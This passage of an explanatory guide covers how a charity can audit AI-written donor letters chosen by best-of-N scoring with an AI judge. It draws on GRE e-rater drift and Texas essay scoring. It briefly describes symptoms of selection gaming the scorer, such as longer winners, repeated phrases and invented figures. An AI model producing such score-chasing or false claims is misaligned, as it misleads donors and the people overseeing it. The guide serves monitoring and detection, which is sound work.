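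Suppose that 8 of the 20 flagged letters and 1 of the 50 random winners contain a false claim. Pooling the two groups gives an error rate of 9 in 70, or 13%, which is too high for the same reason as the Texas rescoring figures. The one letter with a false claim in the random sample represents about 20 of the 980 unflagged letters (980 / 50). Adding the 8 flagged ones gives about 28 in 1,000, or 2.8%. This estimate is rough because, with only one case in the random sample, the number of unflagged letters with false claims could be anywhere from one to about a hundred.

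Random audits are therefore a poor way to stop individual bad letters, and the charity can't recall a letter the way an exam board can correct a score. The audits are useful for finding what the flags miss. If the one false claim is a made-up number of people helped, the charity can add a flag for figures that don't appear in its records.

### Drift

A validation can go out of date even if the scorer doesn't change. When ETS introduced e-rater on the GRE in 2008, its average score matched the human average, but e-rater's scores gradually rose to about 0.2 standard deviations above human scores. Essays had changed somewhat in length and vocabulary, so e-rater might have started scoring too high. ETS had current raters score 3,000 essays from 2006–07 without seeing the original scores. Their scores were about 0.23 lower on average than the originals, which suggests that the raters had become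 stricter.

The check-score rule limited the damage. Exact agreement between e-rater and human raters fell from 59% to 57% on issue essays and from 53% to 52% on argument essays, so only a few more essays needed a second reading. Later checks were reassuring. In 2012, raters scored the same 1,308 candidates' essays twice, five months apart, and the average scores were 3.53 and 3.56.

ETS could detect the change because e-rater had stayed the same while the raters changed. Refitting an engine to current human scores, as Texas does, keeps it up to date with how students write but also makes it follow any shift in the raters' standards. The engine and the raters would then continue to agree, and only old essays would reveal the shift. This is why the charity's audit includes old letters. Ten a month are too few to detect a small change quickly, but after six months they would be enough to show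 a shift of about 0.13 points. Such a shift affects the comparison with unselected drafts less, because a stricter rater usually marks both letters down.

Changing the model that writes the letters can immediately invalidate the earlier tests, because the scorer may overrate letters with faults that the old model rarely produced. The charity should repeat those tests and set new limits for its flags. Until then, it can reduce N to 4 and have someone read more of the selected letters.

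A judge can change without notice if its provider updates it. The charity can keep the sixteen drafts for each of 50 old prompts and score them again every month, which requires no human ratings. Some winners will change because of randomness in the judge's scoring, so the charity should first score the set twice on the same day. If 5 of the 50 winners differ between those two runs, but 20 differ a month later, the judge has probably changed.

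A change of readers is harder to detect. If the charity starts writing to people who have never given before, its raters may keep approving letters that suit long-standing donors. The audit results would then stay the same even if the new readers ignored the letters. The charity would need to recruit raters from the new audience and compare donations and complaints between the two groups.

### Responding to signs of trouble

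The charity should decide in advance what it will do if audit results get worse. The table lists some common signs, what each might mean, and a response.

| Sign | What to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Winning scores rise while audit ratings stay flat | Scores of the stored drafts: if they have risen too, the judge has changed, and if not, the new drafts probably have | Reduce N to 4 and repeat the comparison of winners |
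| Winners get longer | Length of unselected drafts: if they have grown too, suspect the model or its instructions | Change the instructions, or correct the score for length if only the winners have grown and readers see no benefit |
| The same phrases appear in unrelated appeals | Whether the phrases are more common in winners than in unselected drafts | Have one person read 20 recent letters together, and send drafts that reuse the phrases to a reader |
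| Winners are no longer better than unselected drafts | Results for each kind of letter | Stop selecting by score for the kinds where the gain has gone |
| Ratings fall for winners and unselected drafts alike | Ratings of the old letters | Retrain the raters if those have fallen too, and otherwise investigate the model |
| Complaints concentrate on one kind of letter | A random sample of that kind | Have a person approve those letters until the cause is clear |

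A better model will raise both scores and ratings, so a rise in winning scores is not a problem in itself. Repeated phrases need a separate check because a rater may like each letter without noticing that they are all alike. ETS runs similarity-detection software on all GRE essays, according to its *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*. The charity can run the same kind of check on its winning letters.

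Texas pauses scoring if the engine doesn't reproduce human scoring closely enough, then reprogrammes the engine and rescores all affected answers, the agency told The Austin Chronicle. The charity could similarly stop sending letters automatically if, say, three months of audits show no gain from selection, or as soon as a reader finds a seriously misleading letter. If a reader does find one, the charity should also search the letters it has already sent for the same fault and correct any false claims with the donors.

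David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, told the newspaper that he worries most about monitoring over time, because "people stop checking". They are more likely to stop after a long run of good letters. The GRE programme monitors its raters' accuracy by including essays with already established scores in their work. The charity can similarly add an occasional letter with a known false claim to the audit pile and see whether its readers find it.
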